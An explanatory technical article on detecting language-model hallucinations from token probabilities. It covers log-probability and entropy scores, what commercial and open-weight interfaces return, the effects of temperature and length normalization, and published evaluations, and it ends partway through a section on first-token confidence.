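# Detecting hallucinations from a language model's token probabilities

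## What token probabilities are and why they might reveal a false answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or that have no basis in the document a user has asked about. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. One way to look for them uses probabilities that the model already computes. At each step of writing, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A detector can turn these probabilities into a score for the finished answer and flag answers that score badly. It doesn't need an outside source of facts or access to the model's inner workings.

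The method takes little extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities as it writes the answer. Its weakness is that they measure how likely a piece of text is, not how likely a claim is to be true.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words, from a fixed list called its vocabulary. To continue a text, the model uses the prompt and everything written so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. An answer of forty tokens therefore comes with forty probability distributions, each of which depends on the tokens before it.

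Software usually reports a token's log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, a probability of 0.5 has about −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 has about −4.61. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes very small, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum.

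A company that sells access to a model seldom provides the full distribution. If its interface returns any token probabilities, it often returns a list of top-K candidates, which are the K most probable tokens at each position, with their log-probabilities.

The log-probability describes only the token that the model wrote. Token entropy also takes in the alternatives, and measures how widely the probability is spread over them:

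H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum runs over the candidate tokens v at one position, and p(v) is the probability of each. With three candidates at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the three terms come to 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.90. More and less even distributions give:

| Probabilities of the three candidates | Token entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |

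The last row is the maximum entropy for three candidates. With K candidates, entropy lies between 0 and ln K, a range that *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) gives for its own detector. Entropy computed from five candidates therefore cannot exceed 1.61, while entropy computed over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could in principle reach 11.5. Comparing entropies from two systems requires knowing how many candidates went into each.

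### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is generated content that is false or that lacks support in the source it should be based on. Content can have one of these faults without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, gives the example of a user who supplies a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, then asks where the Games took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but still a hallucination, because the question was about the document. The same fault matters in a summary of a contract, where the reader wants to know what this contract provides rather than what contracts usually provide.

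Bang and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination, meaning output that conflicts with the input or isn't supported by it. They define an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data. They go further than many researchers by excluding plain factual error from the term. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games, its answer is out of date but consistent with those data, so they don't count it as a hallucination.

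Others do count it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, include any nonfactual content. The definition matters for detection because a score that detects one kind of fault may miss another. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 uncertainty scores, many based on token probabilities, on four tasks with three small open models from 2023, and ranked the scores on each task. For a given model, the rankings on different tasks were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation between 0.09 and 0.13.

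Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two false answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers have 0.5 and 0.2. The false answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a false and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if its scores can't be read as probabilities of error.

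### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under the same conditions, sorts detectors into three groups by how much of the model they need access to. A black-box detector uses only the model's output text. It might sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. A gray-box detector also uses the probabilities of the output tokens. A white-box detector uses the model's internals, such as its hidden states (the numbers that pass between layers) and its attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on the others.

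The names for levels of access to a model are not standard, so readers may need to check what each author means by them. Bouchard and Chauhan call methods that use token probabilities *white-box*, as do Agnimo and colleagues. Villani and colleagues write of "black-box access to token logits". *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) also uses *black-box*, for a detector that works from the top-K log-probabilities that interfaces return. In machine translation, the term has been *glass-box*. All of these terms can refer to access to output probabilities and nothing deeper. *Gray-box* is the clearest name for it because it distinguishes this access from a chat window, which shows only text, and from a model whose weights anyone can download and inspect.

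Bouchard and Chauhan point out that many commercial interfaces don't return token probabilities, so gray-box detectors can't be used with them.

### Why spread-out probability might signal an error

The premise of gray-box detection is that a model tends to spread its probability over many candidate tokens when it has not learned a clear answer in training. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model that has often seen his name in training should put most of its probability on "footballer" and very little on "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally plausible, so the distribution is flat. The software still has to pick a token, and one picked from a flat distribution is likely to be wrong.

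In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The researchers didn't examine the token probabilities, but repeated sampling would produce different dates like these if the model had spread its probability over many dates. A birthday can't be inferred from other facts about a person, so a model can only learn it from its training text. According to the paper's theory, if 20 percent of the birthdays in that text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong before any further training.

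An early test on a general-purpose model supported the idea that token probabilities can help reveal false statements. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, and human annotators found something inaccurate in 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers graded detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing would have scored 73.0 for these sentences. Scores built from GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 83.2, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

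### The probability of a token is not the probability of a fact

Token probabilities can fail to reveal a false answer because each one measures how likely the next token is, not whether the finished statement is true. A model can therefore assign high probabilities to the tokens of a false statement or low probabilities to those of a true one.

When a true answer can be worded in many ways, each wording may have a low probability. A model asked about a coin toss, for example, may divide its probability between "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", which are the same answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were early to make this point, in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, where they noted that the log-probabilities of a model like GPT-3 express uncertainty about how to word a claim.

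In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, Xiao and Wang (2021) split the entropy formula into two sums, one over the tokens that would be suitable at a given position and one over the tokens that would be false. Only the second sum bears on hallucination, but a detector measures the total, so it cannot distinguish uncertainty between two good synonyms from uncertainty between a right and a wrong name. Xiao and Wang therefore concede that the mathematics does not establish a strict rule that more entropy means more hallucination. It does show that if the chance of a false token is close to zero, the second sum must be close to zero too.

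The opposite failure, a false answer with a high probability, is more dangerous for a detector. *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper (Wagner and Abend, 2025), gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. A model trained to give correct answers should predict heads on every toss, since that is the best guess, so the probability of the token "heads" should approach 1 even though the prediction has only a 0.6 chance of being right. The paper also cites a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely bother to write that a banana is yellow. Here the probabilities may reflect the training text accurately, but the text gives a skewed picture of the world.

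Wagner and Abend trace the confusion to how developers train models. The first stage, pretraining, fits the model to the distribution of a large body of text. Later stages reward it for good responses, which pushes probability onto the single best response. None of these stages trains the model's probabilities to match the chance that a claim is true, and Wagner and Abend call it a "category error" to interpret them that way. They prefer to have the model state a probability in its answer, although they grant that such stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning they do not match how often the model is right.

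The argument is strong against reading a token probability of 0.9 as a 90 percent chance of truth, but weaker against using token probabilities to detect false answers. A detector only needs false answers to receive lower probabilities than true ones more often than not, and experiments can test whether they do.

### The first experiments

Two studies from before the release of ChatGPT tested whether token probabilities reveal errors in models built for a single task. Xiao and Wang recorded the token entropy each time one of four photo-captioning models chose a verb, and marked by hand whether the verb suited the picture in 400 captions per model. Depending on the model, 0 to 3 percent of verbs chosen at an entropy of 0.8 or less were wrong, compared with 22 to 44 percent of those chosen at an entropy above 4.0. They found the same pattern in sentences generated from Wikipedia tables. Only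 41 percent of the sentences in the top 5 percent by average entropy were faithful to the table, compared with 99 percent of those in the bottom 5 percent.

Across all the words, not just these extremes, uncertainty correlated only weakly with hallucination. Xiao and Wang trained several copies of each captioning model, which let them separate disagreement between copies from the uncertainty within each copy. Disagreement correlated more strongly with hallucination (0.27 to 0.36) than the remaining uncertainty did (0.13 to 0.30). A user with one distribution from one model cannot separate the two. Two captions, which Xiao and Wang admit to having picked for effect, show that a word can have high entropy whether it is right or wrong. One model correctly wrote "motorcycle" at an entropy of 4.80 for a photograph of a motorcycle overgrown with vines, and mistakenly wrote "cake" at 5.29 for a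 photograph with candles in the background that looked like cakes. They also warned that a very confident model can still hallucinate.

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied hallucinations in machine translation at the level of whole sentences. They trained a German-to-English system, ran it on about 1.3 million sentences it had not seen, and applied a range of detectors to the output. Professional translators then examined 3,415 of the translations and found 294 hallucinations. Some were almost completely unrelated to the original. For example, a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became a statement that the hotel is in the centre of the city, close to the train station.

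The simplest detector, the average log-probability per token, did best. It beat methods designed specifically for hallucinations, including one based on repeated phrases and another based on odd attention patterns. It also matched COMET, a quality measure that has the advantage of comparing each translation with a human one. The result helped to make sequence log-probability a standard baseline, but the test conditions were favorable. Guerreiro and colleagues counted only translations detached from the source as hallucinations, and left out mistranslated names and dates, which are closer to the errors that worry chatbot users. The translators also saw only sentences that at least one of the compared methods had ranked among its worst, so any hallucination that every method missed was not counted. The score also raised many false alarms. In a random sample of 200 translations it flagged, a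 third were correct.

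## Getting the probabilities from a model

In late 2026, developers often cannot get token probabilities from the leading commercial models. OpenAI returns them only for some models and only with reasoning switched off, and Google has withdrawn them from its Gemini 3 models. Developers can reliably get them from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The probabilities also require care, because the same answer can get different values under different settings.

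### What the interfaces return

OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* lists two relevant settings. One makes the response include the log-probability of each output token. The other adds the K most probable tokens at each position, where K can be from 0 to 20, though the response sometimes contains fewer than K.

Gray-box detection is mostly unavailable for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both log-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Developers can therefore get log-probabilities from GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna when the model answers without reasoning first. If it reasons first, the interface returns no log-probabilities, even for the final answer.

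In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. Developers later reported in a forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests for them had begun to fail on Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and a reply on Google's forum confirmed that the 3.x models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities.

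It is less clear whether the older Gemini 2.5 models still return log-probabilities. J_Kvt still got them from 2.5 Flash, while a user in the other thread had lost them on 2.5 as well. In September 2026 Google limited the 2.5 models to people who had already used them. Google Cloud's documentation still defines the log-probability settings, but a test request is the surest way to check whether a particular model supports them. Providers restrict log-probabilities because a competitor could use the information they leak to copy the model.

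Anyone who runs an open-weight model has far better access to its probabilities. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) collected 20 log-probabilities per position with vLLM, a widely used program for running such models. They note that vLLM always includes the token the model wrote, even if it ranks below the top candidates. Hugging Face's equivalent, Text Generation Inference, also returns log-probabilities for output tokens and top candidates, according to a forum answer in *Add scores output from TGI*. It returns them for prompt tokens only if the operator enabled that option when starting the server. An open-weight reasoning model writes its reasoning as ordinary tokens, so probabilities are available for the reasoning too.

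### What a short list leaves out

A list of K candidates gives only part of the token entropy. Let Q be the probability that remains after adding up the K listed candidates, and M the number of tokens that are not on the list. The unlisted tokens add the least entropy if one of them holds all of Q, and the most if they share it equally:

−Q ln Q ≤ missing entropy ≤ −Q ln Q + Q ln M

For example, a sample response in OpenAI's documentation lists two candidates for the first token of the model's reply to a greeting, "Hello" with a log-probability of −0.317 and "Hi" with −1.319. Their probabilities are 0.728 and 0.267, so Q is about 0.0045. The two candidates contribute 0.58 to the entropy, and if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the missing entropy is between 0.02 and 0.08. Two candidates are enough to estimate the entropy here because they hold almost all the probability.

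*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* uses the same upper bound with a much smaller M, because its software sampled only from the 50 most probable tokens. The smaller M makes the bound tighter, but the bound then applies to those 50 tokens and not to the model's full distribution.

Shapiro and colleagues measured how much probability the top candidates cover in 12 models:

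| K | Share of probability covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57–65% |
| 5 | 88–98% |
| 10 | 93–99% |
| 15 | 94–99% |
| 20 | 95–99.7% |

They conclude that entropy computed from 20 candidates closely approximates the full value. But the bound allows a larger error at the low end of their range. If 5 percent of the probability is missing and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the unlisted tokens could add as much as 0.73 to the entropy, which is more than the entropy of the choice between "Hello" and "Hi".

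*Learned Hallucination Detection* reports a much smaller loss. In 180,000 tokens written by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model from 2025, the median missing probability with ten candidates was below 0.0001. But the median describes a typical position, and most tokens are easy to predict. The candidate list is least complete where the model spreads its probability over many tokens, which is where a detector most needs to measure it.

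Developers also have to choose whether to renormalize, which means dividing the K probabilities by their total so that they sum to 1. Shapiro and colleagues do this, while *Learned Hallucination Detection* uses the probabilities as they are. The choice hardly matters for "Hello" and "Hi", but it can matter a lot when the distribution is flat. Suppose each of 20 listed candidates has a probability of 0.01. Without renormalizing, their entropy is 0.92, less than the 1.10 of an even split between three candidates, so a very uncertain position looks fairly certain. Renormalizing raises the figure to 3.00. The true value is at least 4.61, since no unlisted token can be more probable than a listed one. Renormalizing also hides how much probability was missing, so it makes sense to keep Q separately.

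OpenAI reports a placeholder log-probability of −9999.0 when the token that the model wrote is not among the 20 most probable. One such token in a forty-token answer would pull the average log-probability down to about −250, so a detector has to check for this value before averaging.

### Decoding and temperature

The method used to pick tokens affects which log-probabilities are recorded. With candidates at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, records a log-probability of −0.51. Random sampling records −1.20 about 30 percent of the time and −2.30 about 10 percent of the time, although the model's distribution is the same. Token entropy is 0.90 whichever token is picked, but the choice changes the text that follows and therefore every later distribution. Greedy and sampled answers therefore shouldn't share a score threshold unless their scores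 have been checked to be comparable.

Temperature is a setting that makes sampling more or less random. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before applying the softmax:

p(v) = exp(l(v)/T) / Σ exp(l(u)/T)

Here l(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and a lower one concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. At T = 0.1, the probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become roughly 0.999, 0.001 and 0, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.008.

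A developer therefore needs to know whether the reported values come from before or after temperature scaling. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection*, vLLM and OpenAI's interface typically compute log-probabilities from the original logits, as if T were 1, regardless of the sampling temperature. A developer can check this by sending the same prompt at two temperatures and comparing the values for the first token, which has no sampled text before it. Some users may be unable to set the temperature, since Google deprecated the setting for its Gemini interface in July 2026.

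If an interface reports probabilities after the temperature step, raising each one to the power T and renormalizing restores the distribution at any one position to a temperature of 1. This does not recover the text that the model would have written at that temperature, because a different third token, for example, would have changed the fourth distribution and all the later ones.

Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, got around this by generating twice. They tested 12 open-weight models that answer questions about images. Each model wrote its real answer at a temperature of 0.1, then a second answer at 1.0, used only to measure uncertainty. On short answers, the highest token entropy in the first answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.62. The same measure taken from the second answer reached 0.75, but this approach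 took twice the computation. On long answers, the second pass made almost no difference, with an AUROC of 0.57 compared with 0.56.

The two passes differ in both the text and the sharpness of the distributions, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from each difference. If sharpness accounts for most of the gain, a user whose interface already reports values at a temperature of 1 would benefit much less from a second pass.

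### Scoring a text that already exists

Researchers often want probabilities for an answer that is already saved and labelled. Generating the answer again would usually produce different words, and the labels would no longer apply. Agnimo and colleagues faced this problem with RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. RAGTruth includes the text of the answers but not their logits.

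The solution is called teacher forcing. The researcher joins the original prompt and the saved answer into one text and runs the model over it. At each position in the answer, the model computes a distribution for the next token, and the researcher reads off the probability of the saved token. The model then continues from the saved token, even if it would have chosen a different one. Because the whole text is known in advance, the model can process all the positions in one pass.

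Teacher forcing reproduces the original probabilities only if it uses the same model and prompt that produced the answer. The prompt includes any hidden instructions and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Teacher forcing also requires software that returns probabilities for text it did not generate. OpenAI's chat interface returns them only for output tokens, so it can't score a saved answer this way.

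When the original model is not accessible, researchers sometimes score the text with a different model, called a proxy. Manakul and colleagues tried this in 2023 on their GPT-3 passages, using Meta's LLaMA-30B as the proxy. At finding false sentences, average negative log-probability scored 83.2 with GPT-3's own probabilities but only 75.4 with LLaMA-30B's, not far above the 73.0 expected from guessing. Average token entropy scored about the same with both models, 80.7 with GPT-3 and 80.8 with LLaMA-30B, although GPT-3's score may have been lower because its interface returned only five candidate tokens per position.

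The proxy did worse at judging whole passages, where the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.57 to 0.22 for log-probability and from 0.56 to 0.34 for entropy. A likely reason is that a proxy's log-probabilities partly measure how far the original model's style and knowledge differ from the proxy's. The proxy may assign a low probability to a true sentence if it never learned the fact, and its scores don't show where the original model was uncertain. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, criticized the SelfCheckGPT test for scoring one model's text with another model's probabilities. They built their own test from biographies, using each model's uncertainty scores on text that the same model wrote.

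Proxy scoring can also be a less obvious part of a study. Shapiro and colleagues used teacher forcing to run labelled answers through Llama 3.1-8B and trained a detector on the resulting lists of log-probabilities. Some of those answers came from RAGTruth, a dataset of text generated by six earlier models. For these answers, the detector learned from the probabilities Llama assigned to another model's text. It may still find errors in them, but its results there don't show how well a model's probabilities reveal its own mistakes.

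### From tokens to words

Readers and annotators judge whole words, but a model assigns probabilities to tokens, so a detector multiplies the probabilities of a word's tokens to get the probability of the word. For example, if a model writes a surname in three tokens with probabilities of 0.20, 0.95 and 0.99, the surname has a probability of 0.19. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the first token, because the rest of the name is easy to predict once the model has begun it. Averaging the three log-probabilities instead gives the equivalent of 0.57 per token, which makes the name look much more certain than it was.

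Alternatives to a whole word are harder to obtain. The candidates at the first position are often only the first pieces of other words, and one piece may begin several surnames. Fadeeva and colleagues complete them with beam search, which extends several of the most probable continuations at once and keeps the best ones. This takes extra runs of the model, so the list of candidates returned with a finished answer isn't enough. Single characters can also be split across tokens, as happens with some emoji and non-Latin scripts. OpenAI returns the numerical bytes of each token, which software can join to rebuild the character.

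Some tokens have little to do with whether an answer is true. The sample reply in OpenAI's documentation is "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and 78 percent of its total negative log-probability comes from the first token, where the only real alternative was "Hi". End-of-turn markers, bullet points and the brackets in a data format also have little to do with truth. Most of them have a probability near 1, so including them raises the average and makes the answer look more confident. A detector can leave them out, as long as it does so for every answer it compares.

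Leaving ordinary words out of the score needs more caution. Fadeeva and colleagues give function words such as "the" and "of" a value of 1 in their score, so these words have no effect when the detector multiplies the values of the words in a claim. They identify function words with a standard list from NLTK, a language-processing library. That list also contains "not", "before" and "after", and a mistake in any of these can make a sentence false.

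## Combining token probabilities into one score

To rank answers or flag doubtful ones, a detector has to reduce each answer's token probabilities to a single number. Several simple formulas do this with only one answer and no training data. Some use the probability of every token and others use only the lowest, and the answer's length affects some scores more than others.

An invented example shows how they work. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia in two differently worded prompts. The model gives a false answer to one, "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and a true answer to the other, "It is Canberra, of course". Each answer has six tokens:

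| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | The 0.90 | capital 0.98 | of 0.99 | Australia 0.99 | is 0.98 | Sydney 0.45 |
| True answer | It 0.30 | is 0.95 | Canberra 0.97 | comma 0.35 | of 0.60 | course 0.99 |

### Six scores for the same two answers

In the formulas below, p(t) is the probability of the token the model wrote at position t, H(t) is the token entropy at that position, and T is the number of tokens. To compute H(t) in the example, we assume that three other tokens share the remaining probability equally at every position.

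| Score | Formula | False answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | p(1) × p(2) × … × p(T) | 0.38 | 0.057 |
| Mean log-probability | (1/T) Σ ln p(t) | −0.16 | −0.48 |
| Perplexity | exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(t)) | 1.17 | 1.61 |
| Lowest token probability | min p(t) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Mean token entropy | (1/T) Σ H(t) | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Maximum token entropy | max H(t) | 1.29 | 1.38 |

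Higher probabilities and log-probabilities mean more confidence, and higher perplexities and entropies mean less. All six scores therefore make the false answer look more trustworthy than the true one.

The model was almost certain of "Canberra", which accounts for only 1 percent of the true answer's total negative log-probability. "It", the comma and "of" account for 97 percent, because the model could easily have worded the sentence differently at those points. In the false answer, "Sydney" accounts for 83 percent of the total, but the total is only a third of the true answer's.

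Sequence probability depends on the probability of every token and on the number of tokens. Mean log-probability removes the effect of length by averaging over the tokens. Perplexity converts that average into a number that is easier to interpret. A perplexity of 1.17 means the model was as uncertain as if it had chosen among 1.17 equally likely tokens at each step. Mean log-probability and perplexity always rank answers in the same order, so a detector gains nothing by using both.

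The lowest token probability scores an answer by a single token, regardless of the others. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which applies these scores to computer code, gives the rationale that one low-confidence token may be enough to make the output unreliable. Maximum token entropy follows the same idea but measures how evenly the model spread its probability across possible tokens at the most uncertain position.

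The names of these scores can mislead. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) uses "maximum sequence probability" for the negative logarithm of the sequence probability, so a high value means low confidence. Its "perplexity" is the average negative log-probability, without the exponential. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes perplexity as essentially a form of length normalization. *Functional Entropy* uses "length-normalized sequence probability" for the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This is 1 divided by the usual perplexity, which gives 0.85 for the Sydney answer and 0.62 for the Canberra answer. These differences don't affect the ranking of answers once high values mean high confidence in every version, but a threshold chosen for one version won't work for another.

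### The written token or the whole distribution

Log-probability and entropy can rank answers differently because only log-probability depends on which token the model picked. Malinin and Gales (2020) compared the two on machine translation and speech recognition in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*. They graded each score by its prediction rejection ratio, which measures how quickly the average quality of the remaining outputs rises as the most uncertain ones are removed. A random order scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. Mean log-probability reached 0.46 on English-to-German translation, compared with 0.28 for mean token entropy. On recordings of meetings, log-probability reached 0.67 and entropy 0.57. They explain that entropy relates to the chance of an error at a position, while log-probability relates to the chance that the chosen token is wrong.

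Their scores came from ensembles of ten translation models or six speech models, which few chatbot users could run. Later results for a single language model suggest the opposite. Vashurin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B translate eight test sets into English, and mean token entropy did slightly better than perplexity on all eight, with an average ratio of 0.44 versus 0.41.

The grading may explain part of the difference. Malinin and Gales measured translation quality mainly by word overlap with a reference translation, and they acknowledge that a good translation that uses different words can score badly. Unusual wording tends to have both low probability and low overlap, which would favor log-probability. Vashurin and colleagues used trained quality models that are more tolerant of rewording. Neither log-probability nor entropy is clearly better in general, but entropy is less practical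 because it requires the probabilities of the other candidate tokens.

### What dividing by length assumes

Sequence probability falls as an answer grows because each new token multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of ten tokens has a sequence probability of 0.60, one of forty tokens has 0.13, and one of a hundred tokens has 0.006. A detector with a single threshold might flag only the longest answer, even though every token in all three has the same probability.

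Malinin and Gales therefore divided their uncertainty measures by the number of tokens to compare sequences of different lengths. Mean log-probability and perplexity use the same length normalization. It became common practice, though Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) wrote in *Semantic Uncertainty* that it had little theoretical justification despite its empirical success.

*MARS* (2024) points out that a normalized score is no longer a probability. Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question, each with a probability of 0.5, and one has a single token while the other has four. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.50 for the short answer and 0.84 for the long one. These scores add up to 1.34, and the long answer looks more reliable even though the model was equally likely to give either.

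Kuhn and colleagues point out that dividing by length assumes an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. They consider this roughly true for some tasks and false for others. For example, if the correct answers are names of one or two words, a long answer may be a sign that the model hasn't learned the name, and dividing by length removes that sign.

One test of length normalization used entropy over several sampled answers from a 30-billion-parameter model from 2022. Normalization made a large difference on CoQA, whose questions are about a supplied passage and have reference answers that vary in length. It made no difference on TriviaQA, whose trivia questions have reference answers of a word or a short phrase.

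Normalization can also hide a mistake inside confident text. Suppose the false answer about Sydney continues for another fourteen tokens, each with a probability of 0.98. The perplexity falls from 1.17 to 1.06, so the answer looks more reliable even though the mistake is still there. The sequence probability falls from 0.38 to 0.29, and the lowest token probability stays at 0.45.

### The case for leaving length in

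Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter argue against normalization in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024). They start from scoring rules, which are formulas for penalizing a probabilistic forecast after the outcome is known. One common rule sets the penalty to the negative log-probability of the outcome. Under this rule, a model's expected penalty for its own answers is the entropy over every answer it could give, which researchers can only estimate by sampling many answers.

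Aichberger and colleagues use a simpler rule, with a penalty of 0 if the outcome is the model's most probable answer and 1 if it is any other answer. The expected penalty is then

1 − P(y*)

where y* is the most probable answer and P(y*) is its sequence probability. Under this rule, a single answer is enough to measure uncertainty, and there is no reason to divide by its length. They use the negative logarithm of P(y*) as their score, which ranks answers in the same order.

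Finding the most probable answer exactly would take far too much computation, so Aichberger and colleagues approximate it with the answer from greedy decoding, which may not be the most probable one. Suppose one first token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.5, while another first token has 0.4 and its only continuation has 1. Greedy decoding chooses the more probable first token and produces an answer with a probability of 0.30, although the other answer has 0.40. They report that their score still matched or beat established methods, including ones that sample several answers, across a range of models and tasks.

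Their argument applies to the model's most probable answer, so it gives less support for using the sequence probability of a randomly sampled answer. The rule also counts any rewording of an answer as a different answer, which should matter more for long answers because there are more ways to word them.

### Removing the trend that remains

If length normalization worked perfectly, normalized scores would change with answer length only if answer quality did too. Vashurin and colleagues tested this by fitting a line to each score against answer length. The table gives the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B on normalized scales. A positive slope means longer answers look more uncertain.

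| Score | German–English translation | News summaries | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log of sequence probability | 0.445 | 0.142 | 0.418 |
| Perplexity | −0.076 | −0.261 | −0.109 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.113 | −0.283 | −0.098 |

Sequence probability penalizes long answers, as expected, but perplexity and mean token entropy favor them, probably because later tokens are often easier to predict once the earlier ones have established what the sentence is about.

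UNCERTAINTY-LINE, the correction that Vashurin and colleagues propose, subtracts the fitted line. If u is the original score and L is the number of tokens, the corrected score is

u − (αL + β)

where α and β are the slope and intercept of the line. The result measures how uncertain an answer looks compared with other answers of the same length. Fitting the line requires a set of answers and their scores, but no one has to label the answers as right or wrong.

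This version suits translation, where quality hardly changes with length. In other tasks it does change. Llama's accuracy on the math problems fell as its solutions grew longer, probably because harder problems need more steps, and removing the whole trend would discard useful information. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line that predicts quality from length, and subtract that prediction as well:

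u − (αL + β) − (δL + γ)

If longer answers tend to be worse, the second line slopes downward, and subtracting it makes longer answers look more uncertain. Fitting this line requires labelled answers.

The method was tested on translations by three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and on summaries and math problems with two of them. On translation, with quality measured by COMET, it raised the prediction rejection ratio by an average of 0.09 for sequence probability, 0.05 for perplexity and 0.08 for mean token entropy. The best single result for Llama was on Russian-to-English translation in one test set, where the ratio for mean token entropy rose from 0.41 to 0.59. On Finnish-to-English translation, that ratio rose only from 0.54 to 0.56, and with another quality measure it fell from 0.51 to 0.49.

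The gains on summaries were small, between 0.01 and 0.03 for these scores. On the math problems, perplexity gained 0.09 and mean token entropy 0.08, while sequence probability did not improve. This fits the slopes, since sequence probability already indicated less certainty for longer solutions, while the other scores indicated more. Part of the gain must therefore come from learning from the labels that long solutions are more often wrong, which a detector using only length could also have learned.

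The method assumes the trend is a straight line. Curved fits did not consistently improve results in translation, but Vashurin and colleagues warn that a straight line may not suit dialogue or multi-step reasoning. The tests also measured the overall quality of translations and summaries, which depends on much besides hallucination.

A length correction leaves the false answer ahead in the invented example, because both answers have six tokens and the method subtracts the same amount from each score. It doesn't solve the problem of padding either. Suppose the fitted line predicts a negative log-probability of 0.4 plus 0.1 per token. The short Sydney answer has a total of 0.96 against a prediction of 1.0, which gives a corrected score of −0.04. The twenty-token version has a total of 1.25 against a prediction of 2.4, which gives −1.15, so the padded answer looks far more certain.

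### Reading only the first token

When a model answers in a few words, its first token often commits it to a particular name. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested whether the uncertainty at that point is enough to predict errors. They took the 100 most probable candidates for the first content-bearing token, renormalized their probabilities, computed the entropy H, and converted it to a confidence score:

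confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

The score is 1 if a single candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

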